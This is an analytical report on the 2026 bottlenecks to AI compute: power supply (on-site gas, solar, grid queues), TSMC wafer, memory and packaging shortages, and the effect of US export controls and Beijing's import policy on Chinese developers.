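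Developers clearly think this is worth paying. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for generators that will power AI data centres directly, including about 20 GW ordered between April and June 2026. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of the year. Google, which had long been reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus.

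But Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of computing equipment to be running on on-site gas plants by the end of 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with the 75 GW of generators ordered, because orders include spares and enough capacity for cooling on the hottest days. A 1.4 GW campus in Texas will have 2.3 GW of engines. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators could power about 46 GW of computing equipment. Most of the evidence that on-site gas can work at the scale developers need therefore consists of orders, counted by a firm that sells its data on them.

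### Turbine queues, permits and breakdowns

Gas turbine makers are sold out years ahead. A large gas plant ordered in 2026 may not run until about 2032, according to Combined Cycle Journal, and reported costs rose from $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. A company that needs a turbine sooner can buy another customer's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe one sale in which the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. An AI developer can easily afford that. But the sale only moves a turbine from one project to another, so the industry as a whole gets more turbines only when factories make more.

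Gas turbine manufacturers have reasons to be careful about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, shortly before orders collapsed, and sales slumped again after 2016. Four Western companies make most of the turbine blades, which need rare alloys and extremely precise machining, and Pandey and colleagues think these suppliers would lose the most if AI demand fell away. Piston engines run cooler than turbines and are easier to make. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Orders have shifted towards engines, and the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

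Air permits are harder to get by paying. In most places, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides faces a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good emission controls reaches that limit at about 259 MW if it runs all year, so a plant powering a gigawatt campus would far exceed it.

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus with the late gas pipeline, also ran into this problem. Its developer split the power supply into two turbine plants and offered to cap the emissions of one at 248.9 tons. The state regulator considered a cap so close to the limit unenforceable, and the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.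 In August, New Mexico's supreme court halted the permit proceedings for the new design.

xAI was fast partly because it avoided most of this. For its second Memphis data centre, it put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The federal environmental agency has since closed the exemption that xAI had used for trailer-mounted turbines, Combined Cycle Journal reports, so other developers may not be able to copy this. The neighbours also paid part of the cost. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus after the turbines arrived, according to Ostrovsky.

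On-site plants also break down. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Axios' *Future of Energy* reports that an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already making the air unhealthy. OpenAI's site in Abilene reportedly went down for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment. At Colossus, the GPUs' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI had to install large batteries to smooth it out.

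The risk of outages is a weak objection when a site is used for training. A site that has power 99% of the time loses less than four days of computing a year, while a site waiting for a grid connection can lose several years. Outages do more harm to companies that serve customers, but those companies can keep some capacity at sites with grid power.

### Switching off at peak hours

If data centres used less power in the few hours of extreme demand, the power plants kept for those hours could supply many more data centres for the rest of the year. A Duke University study estimated that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presented the study as a challenge to the consensus that AI needs an expensive construction programme.

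A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Leaving a gigawatt site idle for that long would waste about $21 million by Epoch AI's cost model, far less than even a month's delay would cost. A data centre that reliably switched off when demand peaked would also add nothing to the peak that PJM has to cover.

Some data centres have already accepted terms of this kind. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements in which a data centre takes power from an existing plant beside it. Holbrook and colleagues report that when the grid operator asks, the data centre must cut its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

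Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this widely if it were easy. The chips in a large training run work in step, so an operator can't simply turn off a few racks, and customer demand may peak when the grid is under strain. Batteries or backup generators can cover a short peak, but diesel generators bring back the pollution problem. The 76 GW also refers to power plants, whereas in many places new data centres are waiting for substations and lines.

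### Training across several sites

The largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW, Ostrovsky notes, and a frontier training run may need 10 GW by the end of the decade, but no single site has to supply all of it. In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would need about 830 MW each on average, less than several existing projects will use. In such a run, each site typically trains on its own share of the data and regularly exchanges model updates with the others over optical fibre.

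Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this, because training in one place is simpler. So far they are managing to do so. The record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

Spreading a training run over several sites lets a developer use whatever grid connections it can get, including small ones in places without a long queue. It does not reduce the total power the run needs, so it would not solve a nationwide shortage of power plants.

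### Solar power and the price of waiting

Solar developers can build farms quickly when they are paid enough. In Texas, the maximum output of solar plants rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. A data centre that relies on solar alone needs enough panels and batteries to get through the night and long cloudy spells, which makes its electricity expensive. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) argue that the expense is usually worthwhile because solar is quick to build.

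They compare four ways to power a data centre: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of off-grid solar plant with batteries. The solar plants differ in how they distribute electricity. Panels, batteries and chips all work with direct current (DC), but the grid and most buildings use alternating current (AC). A conventional solar plant therefore needs inverters to convert DC into AC, and the servers then convert it back to DC. An all-DC plant doesn't need inverters.

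Newkirk and colleagues model a site that trains AI on Nvidia H100 chips. They calculate its power demand for every hour of a typical year from measurements of servers during training and from local weather data, which determine the cooling load. A site with 100,000 GPUs must be able to supply about 131 MW. In each simulated hour, solar power goes to the data centre first, any surplus charges the batteries, and the batteries cover any shortfall. They then search by computer for the cheapest mix of panels and batteries that meets demand in 99% of hours, allowing for the ageing of both. For gas, they try combinations of 16 turbine models. They repeat the analysis for 4,317 locations across the United States.

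The all-DC design is on average 18% cheaper than the AC one, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. About half the saving comes from lower losses and half from equipment the builder no longer has to buy. In West Texas, all-DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and the AC version 33 cents. The cost depends more on a place's worst five days than on how much sun it gets in a year, because the batteries have to last through those days. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get almost the same amount of sun, but power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

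On these figures alone, grid power is usually the cheapest. In Houston, for example, it costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gas is also cheaper than solar for large sites in most places, because big turbines are more economical than small ones.

Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that a developer loses while it waits for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + value of idle accelerators) ÷ electricity delivered

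value of idle accelerators = number of accelerators × hours without power × $2.40

The $2.40 is the hourly rent that an H100's owner could earn by using the chip elsewhere. Newkirk and colleagues discount future costs and electricity by 7% a year. They assume that a solar plant takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the region.

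The rent for 100,000 GPUs comes to $2.1 billion a year. A site that size draws around 100 MW on average, so paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.5 adds about $190 million a year to its costs. Over 25 years, at the same discount rate, that extra cost has a present value of about $2.2 billion when the site opens, roughly the same as the cost of leaving the chips idle for one year. As a rough rule, solar in a sunny place is worth its price if it lets the site open more than a year sooner.

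When the cost of waiting is included, all-DC solar is the cheapest choice in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid is cheapest where electricity is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia, or where there is little sun and the wait is short, as in Maine. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. In the median location, solar beats the grid as long as a GPU earns at least $1.61 an hour, but in places with little sun the GPU has to earn more than $4.

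The percentages are shares of points on a map, most of them in places where nobody plans to build a data centre. Newkirk and colleagues also leave out two of the fastest options: rented turbines, which got Colossus running in months, and piston engines, which suppliers were delivering in 15 to 24 months at the end of 2025. A gas plant built from such engines could be ready almost as soon as a solar plant. Solar's lead shrinks a lot when gas arrives one year earlier, so it would probably shrink further if gas took only two years. This may be one reason developers have ordered 75 GW of on-site generators, nearly all of which run on gas.

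The two-year estimate for solar is also optimistic. It assumes that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay and that suppliers can deliver all-DC equipment at a scale nobody has tried, although some of the safety equipment is not yet on the market. Holbrook and colleagues point out that conventional circuit breakers may fail to cut off a short circuit fed by batteries and solar panels. Engines and turbines trip the breakers by sending out five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries and solar panels produce at most about twice theirs.

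Other simplifications favour the grid. Newkirk and colleagues leave out the cost of the new substations and lines that a large data centre may need. They base the length of the wait on the queue for new power plants, because there is no comparable data on large users. This probably understates the wait in Northern Virginia, where data centres have waited up to seven years.

### When the chips are late

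The value of speed in this calculation depends on having accelerators ready to run from the day construction starts. For example, a solar plant might take two years and a grid connection five. If the developer is still waiting for 100,000 GPUs when the solar plant is finished, the plant's power is worth nothing until they arrive.

| GPUs arrive after | Idle time with solar | Idle time with the grid | Value of solar's head start |
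|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2 years | 5 years | $6.3 billion |
| 2 years | none | 3 years | $6.3 billion |
| 4 years | none | 1 year | $2.1 billion |
| 5 years | none | none | nothing |

These values are undiscounted. A delay of up to two years in chip delivery does not change the choice. With a four-year delay, the head start is worth about as much as the extra cost of solar power in West Texas. With a five-year delay, the developer would have paid $2.2 billion more for electricity without running any extra chips.

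Counting the full rent as lost also overstates the loss for a developer that has not bought its chips yet. The rent has to cover the price of the hardware, and a company that knows its power will be late can postpone the purchase, buy newer chips and lose only the profit it would have made. The rent is also unlikely to stay at $2.40 for five years, since H100s lose value as better chips appear. But Newkirk and colleagues think $2.40 is too low for companies that train frontier models, which may value an hour of computing at much more than the market price.

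Few developers expect to wait five years for chips, but a shorter wait can have the same effect when power is quick to get. If a company can get gas engines in two years but must wait three for its accelerators, it gains nothing by paying extra to get the engines in one year.

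## The case that chips and memory limit developers everywhere

Chiam and colleagues argue that late accelerators became the usual problem in 2026. They wrote in March that cloud companies would spend even more on data centres if the industry could make enough advanced chips and memory. A developer can rent a gas turbine to get round a slow grid, but it can't rent extra chip-making capacity. Such a shortage affects every country whose developers buy accelerators made by TSMC, however good the local grid is. Chinese developers are a separate case because export controls push them towards other suppliers.

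In January 2026, an analyst asked C.C. Wei of TSMC about a possible lack of electricity, and Wei replied that cloud companies had told him silicon was the bottleneck. He added that TSMC had also looked into supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found everything "so far, so good" (TSMC, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By June, however, he listed power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers together as bottlenecks (Chen, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, 2026). He said that week that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

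Broadcom, which helps Google and OpenAI design their own accelerators, had too few wafers in December, according to a short EconoTimes news report, *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

TSMC and Broadcom sell chips, and SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, so all three gain when investors believe silicon is scarce. TSMC also has a strong reason to be careful, because it loses billions if it builds factories that nobody needs. During 2026, it raised its planned capital spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. But building a new factory takes two to three years, so this spending mainly shows that TSMC expects strong demand in 2028 and after.

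Stratechery supports Wei's account with statements from executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all said demand for computing exceeded what they could supply. These statements are weak evidence for a chip shortage, because the executives would have said the same if they had been short of power.

### Everyone moves to the same process

In 2025 AI chip designers were short of memory and packaging, not logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues explain why this changed in 2026.

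Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, including the GB200, use a refined version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Their successor, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometre process, as do Google's seventh-generation TPU, Amazon's Trainium3, recent accelerators from AMD and Meta, and many of the ordinary processors and network chips in the same racks. All these products moved to the 3-nanometre process within about a year, while Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were still using it for phone and laptop chips.

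Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI about 45% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. Once AI takes 86% of the output, a shift that large can't happen again, so further growth has to come from new factories or from the 2-nanometre process, which TSMC began using for mass production in late 2025.

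TSMC can't expand quickly because it has run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, according to Stratechery. TSMC did not trust the demand forecasts, and an empty chip factory loses money fast because nearly all of its costs are fixed. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

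The first of TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories is due to start mass production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona should follow in the third quarter. A second Tainan factory and one in Japan are due in 2028. These dates come from *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 call with investors.

TSMC is converting machines from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and moving some production steps to other factories. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. These measures seem to be raising output. Between the second and third quarters, the 3-nanometre share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33%, while TSMC's total revenue grew by 16%. Revenue from 3-nanometre wafers therefore grew by more than 25%, although higher prices may explain part of that.

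Chipmaking machines may be the next problem, since more clean rooms will not help much if there are too few machines to put in them. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion because it ordered its machines well in advance. In October he said their supply was tight. *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by December Wei was publicly, though jokingly, blaming the lack of wafers on the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make the machines.

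Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026. Blackwell does not use the 3-nanometre process, so a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers can't be the direct reason Nvidia did not make more Blackwell GPUs. TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre machines may have contributed, but memory and packaging are likelier limits.

### Taking wafers from phones

Until the new factories open, AI companies can get more 3-nanometre wafers only if other customers, most obviously phone makers, give some up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers would use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, and calculate how many accelerators TSMC could make from some of them.

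| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra seventh-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger shift implies only six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer, which looks low. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the largest size, and each Rubin GPU uses two, so a perfect wafer would yield about 30 GPUs. Some dies are faulty, and the estimate may include the other 3-nanometre chips that each GPU needs in its rack, but the true gain could still be two or three times as large as estimated.

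TSMC has reason to favour AI customers because their dies are larger and sell for more, and their orders are growing much faster than phone makers'. Expensive memory also raises phone prices, which reduces sales and should free some wafers. In March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone shipments would fall by 10% or more in 2026. But TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose by 10% in the third quarter, when phone makers stock up for new models, so it is unclear how much capacity phone makers had given up by then.

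The extra 0.7 million GPUs would need about 1.7 GW at 2.4 kW each, the figure for a GB200 site, and Rubin GPUs probably draw more. The wafers would therefore help only developers who had powered sites waiting. The wafers would also need matching supplies of memory and packaging.

### Why memory is scarce

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as standard DRAM to store the same amount of data, and HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, takes nearly four times as much. When a memory maker switches a wafer to HBM, the market therefore loses three or four times as much ordinary memory as it gains in HBM.

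Accelerators also need more memory with each generation. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell GPUs, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second per connection, but memory makers struggle to reach that speed without discarding many chips. Each CPU in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 GB of standard memory, up from 512 GB in the previous generation. AI data centres' demand for HBM therefore competes for DRAM supply with their own demand for standard memory, as well as with demand from phone makers.

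Weak sales of phones and laptops would free some memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if consumer shipments fell by 25%, the DRAM saved would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. This overstates the gain, because the same wafers would yield only a third as much HBM, enough to meet about a quarter of demand. Their main forecast is a fall of 10–15%, and by the same calculation a 10% fall would allow about a tenth more HBM. They think memory makers had already planned for a decline of this size.

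Still, a tenth more HBM would more than cover the 0.7 million extra GPUs in the table. At 288 GB per Rubin GPU, they would add only about 5% to the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues expected for 2026. At 20 GPUs per wafer, the same phone wafers would yield over two million GPUs and add about 15%, so memory could run out before the wafers did.

Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from standard DRAM to HBM. HBM was once far more profitable, but the shortage raised the price of standard DRAM until it was about as profitable or more so. Suppliers had already agreed on HBM prices for 2026, so Chiam and colleagues expected the 2027 contracts to give AI companies their first real chance to outbid other buyers.

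Nvidia approved three suppliers of HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), a consulting firm's report. SK Hynix was expected to supply 60–70% of the HBM for Rubin and Samsung 20–30%. The consultants conclude that Nvidia's approval had become scarcer than manufacturing capacity. This is hard to believe, since Nvidia wants more memory and can approve any maker whose product works. More likely, few factories can make HBM4 that is fast enough, which would itself be a shortage of manufacturing capacity.

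### Packaging and smaller parts

The evidence on advanced packaging in 2026 conflicts. In March, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's packaging supply as tight but easing. According to TechSoda, the market researcher TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end, as TSMC's capacity rose to 120,000–140,000 wafers a month.

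Yet in July Wei said packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked whether he feared competition from Intel's packaging technology, Wei welcomed it because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if some customers could have got more wafers but could not get them packaged. TSMC was then earning more from wafers than from packaging, so it had little to gain by inventing a packaging shortage.

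Packaging is easier to get outside TSMC than 3-nanometre wafers are. Firms such as Amkor and ASE can do some of the work, and Google and Amazon have begun to adopt Intel's packaging for some of their chips. TSMC also plans its packaging capacity to match its wafer supply, since packaging lines are useless without dies. The two should therefore run short at about the same time, and small planning errors determine which one limits output in a given quarter.

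An accelerator also needs a substrate, the small board underneath it, and a rack needs circuit boards and optical parts that turn electrical signals into light. In December, Broadcom named optical parts and circuit boards as bottlenecks, EconoTimes reports. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that in September its chief executive, Hock Tan, hoped a factory in Singapore would ease a substrate shortage during the next financial year. A missing part worth a few dollars can hold up a finished accelerator, but makers can usually expand production of these parts faster than TSMC can build a chip factory. Broadcom increased its laser production capacity in 2026 and plans to add much more over the following two years.

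### What was scarcest in autumn 2026

Advanced wafers were probably the scarcest part by the autumn, at least for Rubin and other 3-nanometre accelerators. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity were all still short in mid-September. In October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reports, and it decided to build the second Tainan factory. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders. EconoTimes reports that supplies of both wafers and packaging should stay tight through 2028.

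Memory could be just as scarce, but the detailed estimates for HBM date from March and mid-year. The autumn evidence comes mostly from TSMC, which knows more about its own wafers than about memory.

Profit margins do not show whether memory or wafers are scarcer either. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Scarcer memory could explain the gap, but so could TSMC's choice to hold its prices down while memory makers let theirs rise much further. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase, so TSMC decides how many wafers each one gets. The price of a wafer is therefore a poor guide to its shadow price (the value to customers of one more wafer), which may be several times higher.

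In October, however, Tan said that Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory and that capital would be the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. In September he had worried about data-centre sites, and by December the reported problem was wafers again. Broadcom serves several customers whose projects are at different stages, so all three statements could be true, but none is good evidence about the whole industry.

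### How chips can be scarce while others sit idle

Even when new chips are scarce, some existing chips may lack power. "We can ship significantly more," Tan told investors in September. He expected to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, enough for about 30 GW of computing, but warned that customers might not have all of it running by then. He mentioned late buildings and the memory shortage, Millward reports.

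A large stock of idle accelerators can look like a severe power shortage even when chip production is the limit. Suppose factories ship 100,000 accelerators a month and each one waits three months for a powered building. At any time 300,000 are idle, but 100,000 start work every month, as many as the factories make. Ending the delay would add 300,000 running accelerators once, while higher chip production would increase the number that start every month, as long as new buildings kept pace. If buildings could take only 80,000 a month, the idle stock would grow by 20,000 a month and extra chips would add nothing. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the stock of idle accelerators is growing faster than shipments, which a remark like Nadella's about chips he couldn't plug in does not show.

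The chip shortage can leave chips idle. A company whose building is six months late could sell its accelerators to a rival with spare power, but it will usually keep them because it would have to wait for new ones. Companies also have reason to order early and ask for more than they need, much as data-centre developers request grid connections in several places. Wei acknowledged this in July, when he said that each customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth".

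TSMC therefore checks whether its customers have anywhere to put the chips. By October it had sent staff to inspect data-centre construction and power supply in the United States. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared, according to 张. Even after allowing for power and customers' finances, TSMC estimated that demand exceeded what it could make. This is better evidence than the cloud companies' assurances in January, because TSMC would suffer if its chips ended up in storage and customers stopped ordering. But TSMC has not published its inspectors' findings, and it deals mostly with the largest buyers, who secured their power early.

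ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) also cites a less reassuring June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Some of the unstarted projects were probably speculative and had no chips on order. Others may have belonged to smaller developers, who could be short of power even while Google or Microsoft had finished buildings waiting for chips from TSMC.

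## The case that accelerator supply limits Chinese developers

American export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced accelerators made by TSMC, even if they have buildings ready to house them. On 18 November 2026 Martin Lau, president of the internet company Tencent, told investors that its next AI model might take longer to arrive because there was less advanced computing to train it on. According to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, Lau called the latest restrictions an obstacle for every Chinese developer, since they reduced what a company could rent or build abroad.

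Lau was much more relaxed about inference, or running finished models for users. He said Chinese chips could fully support it because Tencent's models were efficient. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, added that the restrictions had not hurt the cloud business and that Chinese chips were producing far more output than the company had imagined a year earlier. Lau's admission about training is more credible than these assurances, because executives like to reassure investors and Beijing welcomes praise for domestic chips. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Alibaba is also counting on Chinese chips to grow its cloud business.

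A chip shortage partly explains the jump in Tencent's capital expenditure, which reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). The 2025 figure was low partly because Tencent couldn't get enough chips. It told investors late that year that the shortage would keep its annual spending below plan. Much of the 2026 spending was prepayments, which Mitchell described as abnormally high in the second and third quarters, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Buyers who pay this far ahead are usually competing for scarce supply. Lau expects equipment to stay expensive through 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028.

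Other developers had reported shortages earlier. In January 2026 Zhipu limited daily sales of subscriptions to its coding assistant because it was short of computing capacity. Zhipu gave up revenue by doing this, which makes it better evidence than a remark to journalists. The same month Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing capacity and left little for research. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

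### How the export controls cause the shortage

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening its export controls since October 2022. The controls cover finished chips, chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each limits a different step of production.

The controls on chips stop Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to Chinese companies and TSMC from making comparable ones for Chinese designers. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Huawei's best chips as almost as good as Nvidia's H100 but dependent on TSMC wafers that Huawei could get only by evading the controls.

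Without TSMC, Chinese designers rely mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and export controls bar it from selling them to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints a fine layer in several passes instead of one. Every pass takes time and can introduce a defect, so a wafer takes longer to finish and yields fewer working dies.

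The controls on memory, in place since December 2024, cut Chinese companies off from most foreign HBM. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has had to develop its own while also facing restrictions on chipmaking machines. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. According to press reports that month, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026.

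If both figures were right, a memory shortage would limit Huawei's output to half of its plan or less, and the spare dies would go into storage. A shipment of foreign HBM would then raise output at once, while better lithography machines would add nothing that year. Huawei has announced its own HBM, which could close some of the gap, and it may have had older memory in stock.

### How many accelerators China makes

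Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely even for 2025, which is over. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated about 800,000. Much of the difference comes from SemiAnalysis counting accelerators assembled from a stockpile of dies that TSMC made before it learned they were for Huawei. Huawei can use that stockpile only once.

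A 910C performs about 80% as many calculations per second as an H100, so an output of 250,000 to 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would equal 200,000 to 480,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. If it contained only 910Cs, it would need about 100,000 of them, between a sixth and two-fifths of the year's output.

Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators, but much of their production competes with Huawei's for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines. They therefore add less to the national total than their separate plans suggest.

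Chinese accelerators also use more silicon for the same work. The AI Futures Project cites a SemiAnalysis finding that a large Huawei system needed about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's leading server to match its performance. Huawei built that system with Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory. A version built with SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory would presumably need even more area.

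### The H200s in Hong Kong

Nvidia could legally sell Chinese companies the H200 for part of 2026. This accelerator performs as many calculations per second as the H100 and has more memory. President Trump agreed to allow sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25% tariff there. The American government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

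In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then the Chinese government was also restricting purchases. Officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

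Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At $34,000 each, the H100's price at release, that would pay for about 70,000 chips, which roughly fits the number that several companies had received. If the $2.4 billion covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, and the chips can't have arrived much before that quarter if Kessler was right in July. Server makers or intermediaries may have bought the rest, in which case Nvidia might not record them as Chinese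 sales. The anonymous sources may also have been wrong. The licences would have allowed up to about a million chips, so 600,000 is at least legally possible.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Her statement also covers the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. As of early December 2026, Nvidia had stopped exporting both chips, and Beijing had not approved large imports of the H200s already waiting.

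American controls explain only part of the shortage. They still keep out Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, but Beijing's import policy limits the supply of H200s. While hundreds of thousands of H200s wait at the border, another American licence for them would not give Chinese developers more computing power. The Chinese government is accepting slower training for now because it wants companies to depend less on American technology.

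Chinese companies can also buy products too weak for the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, AsiaOne reports. The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's 2023 rules require a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. If that is also the ceiling for the graphics card, each card has at most 30% of an H100's performance, and three million cards equal at most 900,000 H100s. At about $11,700 a card, buyers would be paying at least $38,000 per H100-equivalent. That is more than an H100 cost when it came out in 2022, and few companies would pay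 it if they could freely buy something better.

Nvidia's RTX Pro cards have so far used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and lacked the fast links that let many accelerators train one model together. The order will therefore probably help inference more than training.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't import an accelerator can rent one in another country. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, say, while engineers in Beijing use them over the internet. For years the controls mainly covered where a chip was shipped, which allowed such rentals. Lau's remarks suggest that Tencent's training plans relied on them.

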